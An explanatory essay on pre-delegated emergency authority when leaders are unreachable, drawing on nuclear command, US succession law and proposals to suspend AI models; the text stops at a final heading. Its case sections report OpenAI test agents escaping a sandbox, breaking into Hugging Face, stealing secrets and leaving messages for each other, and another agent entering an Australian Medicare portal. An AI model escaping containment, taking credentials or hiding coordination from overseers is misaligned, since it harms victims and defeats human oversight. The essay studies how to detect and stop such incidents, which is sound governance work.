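# Pre-delegated authority for fast-moving emergencies when leaders are unreachable

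## What pre-delegated authority is

Pre-delegated authority is permission, given in advance, for an official below the head of government to take a grave step when there is no time or no way to ask. Naval captains had such permission for centuries. The best-documented modern examples concern nuclear weapons. American lawmakers are now considering emergency powers over AI systems, and these powers raise the same problems.

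Suppose it is 3:10 a.m. at a national cybersecurity agency. A software company's update server is sending out code that wipes hard disks. Two hospital groups have lost their records since 2:30, and a third is losing them now. The duty officer has the logs, and two analysts agree on the cause. Engineers at the hosting company could take the server offline in about a minute, and the officer has the company's phone number. But the officer cannot legally order this, because only the minister has that authority. The minister is on a flight over the Atlantic with no working phone, and the deputy minister is not answering.

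Pre-delegated authority is authority that a leader grants before an emergency to a named official, who may use it only if stated conditions hold. For example, a minister might sign a paper allowing the duty officer to give an order in an emergency if the minister cannot be reached. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 chapter comparing nuclear with cyber command, Feaver and Geers describe leaders authorising military action "in advance, without knowing exactly when and how it will be used", which they say leaders would much prefer not to do.

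The leader's reluctance to give up the power separates pre-delegation from ordinary delegation, without which little in a country would get done, according to the same chapter. A passport officer uses delegated power all day, while a pre-delegated power may go unused for decades.

One part of such a grant is the trigger, the set of facts that must hold before the official may act. In the hospital case, the trigger might be that destructive code is spreading and that neither the minister nor the deputy has answered for ten minutes. President Eisenhower's nuclear instructions to his commanders in the 1950s also included a condition about unreachable leaders, and by Burr (2001)'s account the instructions lapsed as soon as it became possible to reach the president or a successor. For AI emergencies, the first condition, which defines the emergency itself, is largely missing. Somani, Friedman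 and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when an AI system's escape from human oversight should set off an emergency response. An official facing such an escape now would have to define the trigger and decide whether it had been met within the same fifteen minutes.

Sub-delegation happens when the holder passes the power to someone the original grantor did not name. For example, a duty officer going off shift might tell a junior analyst to use it if necessary. A grantor can forbid this, but then nobody can use the power while its holder is asleep.

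Two other parts govern what happens after the order. A confirmation deadline is the time by which a senior official or a court must approve the order to keep it from lapsing. Reversal authority is the power to cancel the order, which may belong to someone other than the person who gave it. Drafters tend to neglect this stage. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt dangerous machinery and AI systems, surveyed forty AI governance instruments. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified when it may start again.

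Authority is also different from ability. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, an essay on how the smaller nuclear powers control their weapons, uses "delegate" to mean ceding the ability to fire, regardless of who has the right to. A British missile submarine carries everything its crew would need for a launch, whether or not the crew is authorized to launch. Narang argues that in this sense all nuclear states delegate sooner or later and only the timing varies, though the same essay allows that some might never hand their military a usable weapon. The duty officer more or less has the ability to act but has no authority. The minister's paper would provide the authority, but it would still be useless if nobody at the hosting company answered the phone.

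### Succession, improvisation and automatic triggers

Succession rules name who takes over an office, with all its powers, when its holder is dead, disabled or absent. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a study of the American president's control over the bomb, distinguishes this from delegation, in which a president passes authority downwards, whereas succession transfers it when the president is incapacitated. Succession may not help in the hospital case, because the minister is well and will land in four hours. The office passes to a successor only if a few hours out of contact counts as absence, and the duty officer would then have to find that person. Feaver and Geers prefer pre-delegation partly because a leader can make the grant as narrow or as broad as the case needs, while a successor gets every power of the office.

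The officer could also improvise, acting without authority and accepting the consequences afterwards. There is a respectable argument for leaving things like that, because an official who expects to answer personally for the act will want very good evidence first, and a power that nobody has granted can't be misused when there is no emergency. But the argument holds only if the officer can act alone, and the duty officer needs an engineer at the hosting company to carry out the order. That engineer has to decide whether to obey a stranger who has no legal power to give it, while customers who may sue are already calling. Pre-delegation removes the doubt about the officer's authority. On Feaver and Geers' account, the instructions replace the order that the leader would presumably have given, and so make the act legal.

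Pre-delegated authority relies on a guess, made calmly in advance, about what the minister would want in an emergency that hasn't happened yet. Without it, the officer would have to make the same guess during the emergency. Chatham House, the London policy institute, similarly recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements for AI crises, because decision-makers will have little time and should not have to negotiate from scratch.

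With an automatic trigger, no person decides. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls these triggers circuit breakers. The paper's examples are the rule that halts American share trading in a steep fall and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when its readings leave the safe range. Engineers install circuit breakers beforehand, and they act without an order and reset quickly. Gruetzemacher contrasts them with deliberate measures, which someone has to authorise and which stay in force until checks show that the danger has passed. A more frightening example of an automatic trigger is the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, which provided for a nuclear response if its sensors detected the physical signs of a nuclear strike.

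A pre-delegated official can see that every condition holds and still decline to act, perhaps because the traffic matches a drill that the hospitals had scheduled for that week. Such judgement takes minutes, which some emergencies don't allow. Feaver and Geers think that in many cyber attacks the damage is done before a commander could collect the evidence, so leaders should authorise an automated defence in advance. Pre-delegation to a person therefore suits a fairly narrow band of emergencies, which move too fast for the minister to decide but still give the officer time to judge.

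### Two errors and the always/never dilemma

Any arrangement for emergency action can go wrong if the official fails to act when action is needed, or acts when it is not. Perez illustrates both problems with the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press without asking. Pressing it needlessly can injure riders, because the escalator halts suddenly. In February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Everyone on the scene had the authority to press the button, which suggests that giving people authority does not ensure they will act when needed.

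With nuclear weapons, both errors are among the worst possible. Peter Feaver, a political scientist, called this the always/never dilemma in his work on civilian control of the American arsenal, the subject of his book *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want the weapons always to be available when they order their use, even after a surprise attack, but never to be used by accident or without authorisation. Many measures that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet. A coded lock on a warhead can at least delay a rogue crew, but it will also delay a loyal crew if everyone who knows the code is dead. Narang classifies command systems by what happens when central command stops communicating. Some "fail safe", leaving the weapons unusable, and others "fail deadly", leaving them with people who can fire them.

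Feaver and Geers explain why pre-delegation pushes a system towards "always". The permission exists for cases in which contact with the leadership has broken, so the holder must already have everything a valid order requires. This means that the holder "must be able to make an unauthorized use look authorized" to everyone further down the chain, and the system then depends on the holder's integrity to prevent misuse. They add civilian control of the military as a third demand, which pre-delegation also strains, and speak of a trilemma. Giles David Arceneaux, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, concludes that states that hand over the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis run a higher risk of unintended escalation.

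The argument is slightly weaker outside nuclear command. An underground missile crew cannot check whether the attack is real, whereas the engineer at the hosting company can look at the server. But the engineer still cannot check whether anyone really tried to call the minister.

Feaver and Geers doubt that the dilemma carries over to computer networks, because cyber attacks did not threaten a country's existence, at least when they were writing in 2017. This is a fair point, and lower stakes do change how serious each error is. But the duty officer still faces both errors, and a rule that makes one rarer will usually make the other more common.

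### Orders that someone can take back

Network isolation means disconnecting a computer, site or service from the networks it uses. Model suspension means stopping an AI model from being run or used, for some users or for all. Like a nuclear order or the shoot-down order of 11 September 2001, an order of either kind may be useless if it comes an hour late. But isolation and suspension can be reversed, for example by putting a server back online. NTI's *Nuclear Use Authority* notes that a launched missile cannot be recalled or aborted, and shooting down an airliner is also irreversible. Perez records that Anthropic withdrew two of its models from all users in June 2026 after a government directive, and had the public one back in service worldwide on 1 July.

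Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *H* the harm that the order would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the order whether or not the threat is real. On average the order is worth giving when *pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*. For an irreversible order, *C* is fixed once the official gives it. For a reversible one, *C* is roughly the cost per hour multiplied by the hours until someone cancels it. Suppose, using invented figures, that disconnecting the update server costs its customers £1 million an hour, that the order lapses unless the minister confirms it within four hours, and that the code would otherwise do £80 million of damage. An unconfirmed order then costs at most £4 million, so the officer should act if the probability that the threat is real is over 5 per cent. Without the confirmation deadline, the cost would have no upper limit.

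An officer who acts on a one-in-twenty chance will be wrong in nineteen of every twenty such cases. Each mistake may do little harm, and the policy may be right on average, but a power with that record could be hard to defend before a parliamentary committee.

Reversible orders can also do harm. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that an AI shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that an intervention can block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, with wider interventions causing more collateral damage. The widest would cut power on a scale that, Gruetzemacher notes, could affect life-support equipment. Cancelling that order would restore the electricity but would not undo any harm already done. In some systems,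 stopping is itself dangerous. In one of Perez's examples, abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent.

Cancelling can be a mistake too. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before anyone has removed the threat brings back the original danger. Like the person who gave the order, whoever holds reversal authority can therefore err in either direction, by cancelling too early or too late.

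### What a designer has to decide

Drafting a pre-delegation or judging an existing one requires a series of decisions. Their order matters because an early decision can make later ones unnecessary.

1. Is there really no time to ask? The case for a standing permission depends on harm that outruns the fastest realistic consultation.
2. Would better communications or a clearer line of succession do the job instead?
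3. Who should hold the authority, how far down the hierarchy, and may that person sub-delegate it?
4. What conditions should the text set? Tight ones may not fit an emergency that nobody foresaw, and loose ones leave the holder a latitude that the grantor may regret.
5. Who will carry out the order, and can they? Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system, and that current proposals dwell on who should decide rather than on how anyone would do it.
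6. How will a mistaken order come to light, and who can cancel it?
7. What keeps the holder from using the power for some other purpose?

The answers for isolating a network may not suit suspending an AI model that hundreds of millions of people use. Feldgoise and colleagues note that some current proposals would let government officials order an AI shutdown. Each of these proposals also requires a decision about whether anyone below the head of government should hold that power.

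## Working out whether there is time to ask

An emergency response has five steps: detecting the trouble, reporting it to an official with the power to act, deciding what to do, sending the order to the people who will carry it out, and carrying it out. All five must finish before the harm becomes irreversible. Pre-delegation shortens only the decision step, which includes any time spent trying to reach a leader. In the hospital case, detecting and reporting the attack took about forty minutes, and disconnecting the server would take one more minute. Waiting for the minister to land would take four hours, so pre-delegation could remove most of the delay.

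In other emergencies, the delay comes at a different stage. If the code had wiped every disk before the first hospital telephoned, the duty officer's authority would have been useless. On 11 September 2001, the shoot-down order reached the air defence sector only after the last hijacked airliner had crashed. Gruetzemacher separates AI incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible ones, the paper recommends investing beforehand in systems that give a runaway AI less to attack, because by then even an immediate order would not help.

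Suppose a chemical plant will release gas in two hours unless someone disconnects an infected computer, and all the steps except the decision take fifty minutes in total. An official who decides in fifteen minutes can prevent the release, but a minister who needs four hours to decide can't. The minister could also prevent the release if it were six hours away, and nobody could if it were forty minutes away. When the deadline is fixed, advance authority changes the outcome only if the deadline falls between the official's total time and the minister's, which here are 65 minutes and just under five hours.

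### The price of acting sooner

More often the harm builds up hour by hour, and the designer has to estimate how much each hour of delay adds. But an official who decides in fifteen minutes has seen less evidence than a leader who decides in four hours, and will make more mistakes. The rule is to delegate if acting sooner prevents more harm than the extra mistaken orders cause.

Here is an invented example. A government receives alarms that an AI model is attacking other computer systems, and one alarm in 20 is true. A real attack does $10 million of harm an hour, over and above what a suspension would cost, until someone suspends the model. An official with advance authority acts in 15 minutes. The leader takes 4 hours, or 12 in the one case in ten when the leader is unreachable, which makes 4.8 hours on average. The official therefore saves 4.55 hours, and the average gain per alarm, true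 or false, is

0.05 × 4.55 hours × $10m ≈ $2.3m.

The cost comes from the other 19 alarms. The official wrongly suspends the model in 30 per cent of false alarms and the leader in 10 per cent. A needless suspension costs the model's users $2 million an hour. The extra cost per alarm is

0.95 × 0.20 × $2m = $0.38m for each hour until someone reverses the order.

Dividing the gain by the hourly cost gives a break-even point of about six hours. If someone reliably reverses mistaken suspensions sooner than that, the government should delegate. If the review takes a full day, delegating loses nearly $7 million per alarm.

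In general, let *p* be the share of alarms that are true, *h* the harm per hour and *s* the hours saved. Let *e* be the extra share of false alarms on which the official acts, *c* the hourly cost of a needless order and *r* the hours until its reversal. Delegation pays when

*p* × *h* × *s* > (1 − *p*) × *e* × *c* × *r*.

Halving the time to reversal helps exactly as much as halving the official's extra mistakes, and may well be easier. The result also depends heavily on *p*. If one alarm in 100 were true instead of one in 20, someone would have to reverse each mistake within about 70 minutes.

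A narrower grant, which lets the official act only when the leader is unreachable, does better per alarm. The official saves 11.75 hours on each of those alarms, and the break-even point rises to more than 15 hours, compared with just under five on the other nine alarms in ten. But the narrower grant gives up most of the total gain, because in this example even a leader who answers the phone takes four hours.

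### Harm that doubles

Some attacks spread, so each hour does more harm than the last. If the harm after *t* hours is $10m × (2^*t* − 1) and everything else in the example stays the same, the first hour still costs $10 million, but the total reaches $150 million after 4 hours and about $41 billion after 12. The gain from delegating rises to about $211 million per alarm. About 97 per cent of that gain comes from the one case in ten when the leader is unreachable, compared with about a quarter when the harm was steady. Delegating would now be worthwhile even if a mistaken suspension lasted up to 23 days.

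This argument for pre-delegation looks overwhelming almost entirely because of the $41 billion figure. No attack doubles forever, if only because it runs out of machines to infect. If the damage stops growing at $1 billion, the gain drops to about $12 million, 43 per cent of it comes from the unreachable case, and the break-even point is about 31 hours. Delegation is still worthwhile, but anyone who bases the argument for it on exponential harm should also estimate where the growth ends.

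### When the official declines to act

These figures assume that the official and the leader always act on true alarms. In the steady-harm case, an attack that either of them wrongly dismisses would cost $240 million if it ran for a whole day. On that assumption, if the official dismisses one true alarm in ten and the leader none, the gain per alarm falls from $2.3 million to about $1.1 million, and mistaken suspensions have to end within three hours. If the official dismisses one in five, there is no gain.

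Much of that loss is avoidable if the alarm still goes to the leader after the official declines to act. The leader then suspends the model at the usual time, and the official's mistake loses only the hours that a quicker order would have saved. If the official dismisses one true alarm in ten, the gain is still about $2 million. A well-drafted grant of authority would therefore require this. Delegation can also reduce misses, because an official who suspends readily will probably stop some real attacks that a more careful leader would have let continue.

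### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's later technical report gives many of the times to the minute, in UTC. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these looked for the answers elsewhere. They were supposed to be in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, but they got out through Artifactory, an internet-connected service that supplied them with software packages.

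The agents reached the open internet at 00:06 on 8 July. They took their first secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July and ran their own commands on its servers that afternoon. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised program to administrator-level control over several groups of machines, and by early Monday they were downloading source code. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. On 20 July the responders found the link to Hugging Face and told Hugging Face about it. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part the next day.

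Eleven and a half days passed between the escape and the alarm, and another five and a half hours between the alarm and the first stop, so detection took up 98 per cent of the time. Even a head of government who was reachable throughout could have done nothing about that delay, at least based on what OpenAI's responders knew.

Hugging Face knew more. On 16 July it announced the break-in and attributed it to an autonomous AI system, but it did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own hardware to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An official with the power to suspend AI models would have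 known that day that the alarm was real, but not which model to suspend.

The agents also did harm in the five and a half hours after OpenAI's own alarm. By 14:43 they were using stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from an OpenAI store, and by 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines. OpenAI does not describe anyone waiting for an executive's permission, but it now plans to clarify who may pause such activity and who approves a restart, which suggests there was some doubt about this. Carrying out the response was slow as well. In the early hours of 20 July, responders were still removing 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Staff did not finish shutting down the model family's known workloads until 23 July, and they found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

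There had been earlier warnings. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders discovered that someone had taken over Artifactory with administrator powers. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling that response did not see the significance of the agents' messages.

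The June decision is the strongest evidence against expecting pre-delegation to solve the problem. The alarm was true and reached people who were awake and on duty. They considered stopping the run but let it continue, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. In the terms of the invented example, the person closest to the alarm dismissed it. A written grant of authority might have made no difference unless it also told them what to do when in doubt.

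OpenAI's new procedure does this. Its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page people at any hour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. This is pre-delegated authority inside a company, with a presumption in favour of using it. If the rule had covered the alarm of 19 July, responders would have had to pause the tests by about 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents are known to have been reading the secrets. The rule will presumably interrupt many harmless tests, but OpenAI can tolerate many false alarms because *c* is low: a paused test inconveniences a few researchers, whereas suspending a public model affects everyone who uses it.

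OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company made it after studying what the agents had done.

### The Medicare portal

Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The clearest record of how a government learned of such an incident comes from Australia, where another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

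The agent had been researching medical spending for an OpenAI team. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it got into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, they emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first noticed the email during a daily inbox check the following afternoon. The agency's security team confirmed the flaw on 15 September, after a weekend.

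Anthony Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that Services Australia told the national cyber security centre about the breach on 15 September and its own minister at the end of that week, and that his office heard at the weekend. He announced the breach from New York on 24 September, Australian time.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
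| From break-in to detection by OpenAI | 8 days | up to 54 days |
| From detection to telling the victim | 1 day | at least 29 days |
| From telling the victim to public disclosure | 1 day | 14 days |

News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in, and the government took another nine days to pass the news on to that office. Albanese's trip abroad does not seem to have caused any delay. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) notes that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, was acting in his place, and that both men addressed the press within hours of each other.

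No emergency order could have prevented this break-in, which was apparently over by early morning. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", since the agent had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. But the flaw that let the agent in still existed when Services Australia confirmed it 88 days later, and any other intruder could have used it in the meantime. A prompt telephone call from OpenAI in August would have got it closed a month sooner, without anyone needing special powers.

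### What responders would need to know

In both cases the bottleneck was late detection and reporting, and unreachable leaders had no visible part in it. A year before the Hugging Face break-in, Somani and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, had identified much of the weakness. They found that detection relies on developers' own pre-release tests and monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators, and that a model may behave differently under test. Detection is harder still for models with openly available weights, because people can run and modify them unmonitored. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. OpenAI's agents had by then used Hugging Face's servers, an account on another company's storage service and a program running on a third company's cloud.

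Their remedies mostly concern information. Governments and developers should agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect one. Developers should write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly, and governments should consider mandatory reporting, protected channels for employees to raise an alarm, and tracking of computing resources. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act and a Californian plan would both set reporting deadlines. An official with fifteen minutes to decide would need to know which model is involved, who is running it and where, which systems it has accessed, and whom to call. In July 2026, nobody had all this information until the 20th, when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared the stolen credentials.

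Shared warning levels might help people recognise what they are seeing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five, starting with normal operation at level 0. At level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled evaluations, while level 2 includes isolated incidents in production (systems in real use). The Hugging Face case fits this scale badly because it was a controlled evaluation at OpenAI but a production incident at Hugging Face. A duty officer who had heard only from OpenAI might have classed it as level 1.

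Two incidents are weak evidence, and they may be unrepresentative, since an attack that staff stop within minutes is unlikely to lead to a technical report or a parliamentary inquiry. Neither incident tested a government's power to suspend a model. Leaders' decisions could also become the main source of delay. If alarms reached governments within 30 minutes, OpenAI's target for its own staff, a leader who took four hours to decide would account for almost nine-tenths of the delay before the order went out. Better detection would therefore make pre-delegation more valuable, provided that the official who received the alarm was more willing to act than the staff on call on 27 June.

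## Succession and communications as alternatives

Before giving a junior official a grave power, a government can try to ensure that someone with full authority is always reachable. It can improve the leader's communications or name successors who take over when the leader is absent. Either way, a senior person makes the decision, and that person will presumably be about as careful as the leader and suspend no more harmless systems than the leader would.

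Succession shortens the delay when a leader can't be reached, but not when a reachable leader takes hours to decide. In the invented example of an AI model attacking other systems, suppose a perfect line of succession cut the delay for an unreachable leader from 12 hours to the usual 4. If the harm builds up steadily, this would save an average of $0.4 million per alarm, less than a fifth of what the pre-delegated official saves before subtracting the cost of the official's extra mistakes. Succession would save far more if the harm kept doubling.

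### Getting through to the leader

American departments plan their communications in layers. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), written to keep departments running through disasters, describes four. Staff try the usual telephone or internet connection first, then perhaps a mobile phone, then a satellite phone, and finally something like a mobile radio, which may be slow. The directive acknowledges that without prior arrangement, the person at the other end of a satellite call is rarely listening. A satellite phone would have helped the minister over the Atlantic only if someone on board had switched it on.

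With enough preparation, a leader can respond quickly from far away. On 2 January 2024 Kathleen Hicks, the US deputy defense secretary, was on holiday in Puerto Rico, where her staff had put up a tent for secure communications. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Defense Department's internal watchdog, found that an aide emailed her a request at 3:15 p.m. and that she had dealt with it by 3:20, while walking down a street in San Juan.

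No government could afford this for every official, but it might be able to for the few whose approval an emergency could require. The harder problem is that the emergency may also disrupt communications, as an attack on telephone networks would. On 11 September 2001, it was hard to keep a line open even from the US president's aircraft.

### A president who is well but silent

American law provides in detail for a president who dies, resigns or falls ill, but it deals poorly with a healthy president who cannot be reached, such as one aboard a plane whose radio has failed.

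If a president dies, the vice president becomes president at once. If neither can serve because of death, resignation, removal, "inability, or failure to qualify", the Presidential Succession Act of 1947 passes the job to the Speaker of the House of Representatives (U.S. Code, *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President*, 2024). Next comes the president pro tempore of the Senate, by custom the longest-serving senator of the majority party. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 3, §19*, the line then runs through the cabinet, from the secretary of state to the secretary of homeland security, and includes only people whom the Senate approved before the vacancy.

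The act has no effect while the vice president can serve. The Speaker must resign from the House before acting as president, and a cabinet secretary who takes the presidential oath gives up the cabinet post, so few politicians would agree to fill in for an absence as short as a four-hour flight.

Section 3 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the Constitution, which took effect in 1967, lets the president temporarily transfer power to the vice president. The president sends the Speaker and the president pro tempore a letter declaring that he or she is unable to do the job, and the vice president acts as president until the president reclaims the powers with a second letter. President Biden used this procedure for a colonoscopy in November 2021, and Kamala Harris held the powers for 85 minutes. The transfer takes only as long as signing and sending a letter. Because the president must send it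 before losing contact, section 3 can cover a foreseen absence, such as time under anaesthetic, but not a sudden loss of communications.

Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment applies when a president cannot or will not sign a declaration of inability. The vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments, currently eight of fifteen, declare in writing that the president is unable to do the job, and the vice president takes over immediately. The amendment doesn't define "unable". Birch Bayh, the senator who steered it through Congress, spoke of impaired faculties that left a president unable to make or communicate decisions. A president with a dead radio can't communicate decisions but has unimpaired faculties, so a lawyer could argue either way, and the vice president would need an answer within minutes.

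Nobody invoked section 4 in its first fifty years, so there is no record of how long it takes to find eight cabinet members and collect their signatures. Returning the president's powers could take even longer. Once the president declares in writing that the inability is over, the vice president and the cabinet majority have four days to object. If they do, Congress has about three weeks to decide, and the vice president stays in charge meanwhile. This procedure suits a dispute about a president's mental fitness, but it is far too cumbersome for a radio failure that will be fixed within hours.

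Having a designated survivor does not solve the problem of unreachable leaders either. When nearly everyone in the line of succession gathers in one room, as for the State of the Union address, one cabinet member stays away at a secure location. That person has no additional authority and would act as president only if everyone higher in the line, including the vice president, were dead or unable to serve, not just hard to reach.

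### Successors and delegates inside a department

Departments have more freedom, but FEMA requires them to prepare two kinds of document. An order of succession lists, in sequence, the positions whose holders take over a leader's job if the leader dies, resigns or cannot perform it. It must name at least three positions and specify what triggers the change and how staff will learn of it. In the most important departments, at least one of the head's successors should, where possible, work far from the others so that one disaster does not remove them all.

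If each of three people has a one-in-ten chance of not answering, all three will fail to answer only once in a thousand emergencies, provided their failures are unrelated. But at 3:10 a.m. all three are probably asleep, and a network attack could cut them all off at once. A duty officer who calls them in turn, waiting ten minutes for each, will also take twenty minutes to get to the third.

A delegation of authority usually covers a particular function and leaves the rest of the leader's job where it is. FEMA's directive requires the written document to state:

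- exactly what the official may do, with any exceptions;
- whether the official may pass the authority on;
- what circumstances bring it into effect and end it;
- how people will be notified and how long it will last;
- any other limits on it.

The officials concerned must also be told in writing who might take over from whom, and the department's lawyers must help with the drafting. FEMA prefers documents to name positions rather than people, because people leave, but accepts that some delegations must name individuals who hold a particular qualification.

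A drafter could take most of a pre-delegation from this list, which already covers the trigger and sub-delegation. But the list has no provision for reviewing an individual order, such as a deadline for confirming it or a person responsible for cancelling it if it is a mistake. The omission makes sense because the directive is meant to keep agencies working after they lose their offices or their leaders. Its model letter of appointment gives emergency staff 12 hours to get essential functions running, three times as long as the minister's flight.

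### The afternoon of 30 March 1981

A gunman shot President Reagan outside a Washington hotel at 2:27 p.m. Reagan had surgery under general anaesthetic that afternoon. Vice President George H. W. Bush, who was in Texas, flew back on an aircraft with no secure voice link and reached the White House at about 7 p.m.

Shortly after 4 p.m. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, told reporters that he was "in control here, in the White House", until Bush returned. He also said, wrongly, that the secretary of state came third in the constitutional order, after the president and vice president. The Speaker and the president pro tempore both came before him. He said that no military alert was necessary, although Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, had already raised the readiness of bomber crews. The two men then argued about it in the Situation Room. Haig may have meant only that he was managing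 the building, but television viewers could have concluded that he was claiming the presidency.

The White House counsel, Fred Fielding, had the letters for sections 3 and 4 ready. Richard Darman, a senior aide, locked them in his safe, and nobody signed either. Reagan could not have signed the section 3 letter while he was unconscious, and the section 4 letter needed the signature of Bush, who was in the air. For about four and a half hours, the president was in hospital, under anaesthetic for part of that time, and the vice president had no authority to act for him. Reagan signed a bill from his hospital bed the next morning.

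In 1988 a commission at the University of Virginia's Miller Center, co-chaired by Bayh, urged presidents to plan for such transfers in advance and to use section 3 routinely before an anaesthetic. Reagan had already given Bush his powers by letter for bowel surgery in July 1985, from 11:28 a.m. to 7:22 p.m., though he wrote that he doubted the amendment was meant for such short periods. Later presidents used section 3 without that reservation. But these transfers were all for scheduled procedures, and a transfer after an unexpected shooting would still depend on section 4.

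### A deputy who did not know why

When Lloyd Austin was defense secretary under Biden, a transfer of his authority was quick once it started, but the case also shows what can go wrong around such a transfer.

An ambulance took Austin to Walter Reed, a military hospital near Washington, on 1 January 2024, after complications from cancer surgery. He told his bodyguard that they were "not notifying anybody". The DoD Office of Inspector General gave the following account of the next day. In the morning, doctors gave Austin several drugs that could have affected his thinking. At 1:54 p.m. the bodyguard texted a military assistant that Austin had moved to intensive care. The assistant consulted Austin's physician, who advised a transfer of authority. At 2:16 an aide texted Hicks in Puerto Rico that she would receive some of Austin's powers. She replied "Ok" two minutes later, and the transfer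 took effect at 2:22.

Those 28 minutes compare well with anything the presidential rules could achieve. Some of the powers transferred, including authority over missile defence and the defence of American airspace, need constant secure communications. Austin's staff acted because they could not get a secure telephone to him. His senior military assistant, Lieutenant General Ronald Clark, told investigators he would describe it as "a trigger" rather than a decision. Being out of secure contact was therefore enough to transfer authority within the Pentagon, but it is constitutionally unclear whether it would be enough for a president.

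But Hicks did not learn that Austin was in hospital until 1:56 p.m. on 4 January, almost two days later. The White House found out the same afternoon. Austin's staff had assumed that it already knew, because someone had told the president's medical unit. General Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, knew on 2 January that Austin was in intensive care, but by his own account nobody told him that the authority had passed to Hicks.

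A standing directive already let Hicks exercise nearly all of Austin's powers. The main exceptions were powers that the law did not allow him to delegate, including his place in the military chain of command. Those pass to the deputy automatically, without a signature or notice, when the secretary is "unable to perform the functions and duties of the office". So Hicks was acting secretary of defense without realising it. An automatic rule saves time, but it can leave everyone unsure when the power moved. If an airliner had stopped answering its radio at noon on 2 January, while Austin was medicated and no transfer had yet been made, his staff would have had to work out whose order counted.

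Austin took back his powers at 7 p.m. on 5 January without consulting his doctors. On 6 and 8 January he had procedures under sedation. The consent forms included a warning to avoid anything requiring an unimpaired mind for 24 hours afterwards, but the investigators found no sign that anyone considered transferring his powers again.

An internal Pentagon review a month later largely absolved everyone, according to ABC News' *Austin failed to tell Congress or the White House about his health*. The inspector general's harsher report found no harm to operations but concluded that the risks "were increased unnecessarily" (quoted in Military Times' *Watchdog*, 2025). The White House reviewed how cabinet members report their absences, as The Hill's *Pentagon watchdog finds Austin hospitalization scandal increased security risks* notes, and in May 2024 the Pentagon issued its first full directive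 on transferring a secretary's duties. The inspector general still found gaps in the directive, which did not adequately define medical incapacity and left the secretary to decide when to return. The investigators suggested triggers that need no medical judgement, such as an ambulance call or a hospital admission. The department accepted all 20 of their recommendations.

Some transfers since then have covered very short absences. The Federalist's *Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin Went MIA Twice Last Year* (2025), a critical account in a conservative magazine, quotes the inspector general on a transfer to Hicks on 17 June 2024 that lasted about an hour while Austin travelled. The Pentagon failed to notify Congress of the transfer, which the law requires it to do. Still, the minister in the hospital case should have covered the gap in the same way, by transferring authority before boarding the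 plane.

### Britain's improvised deputy

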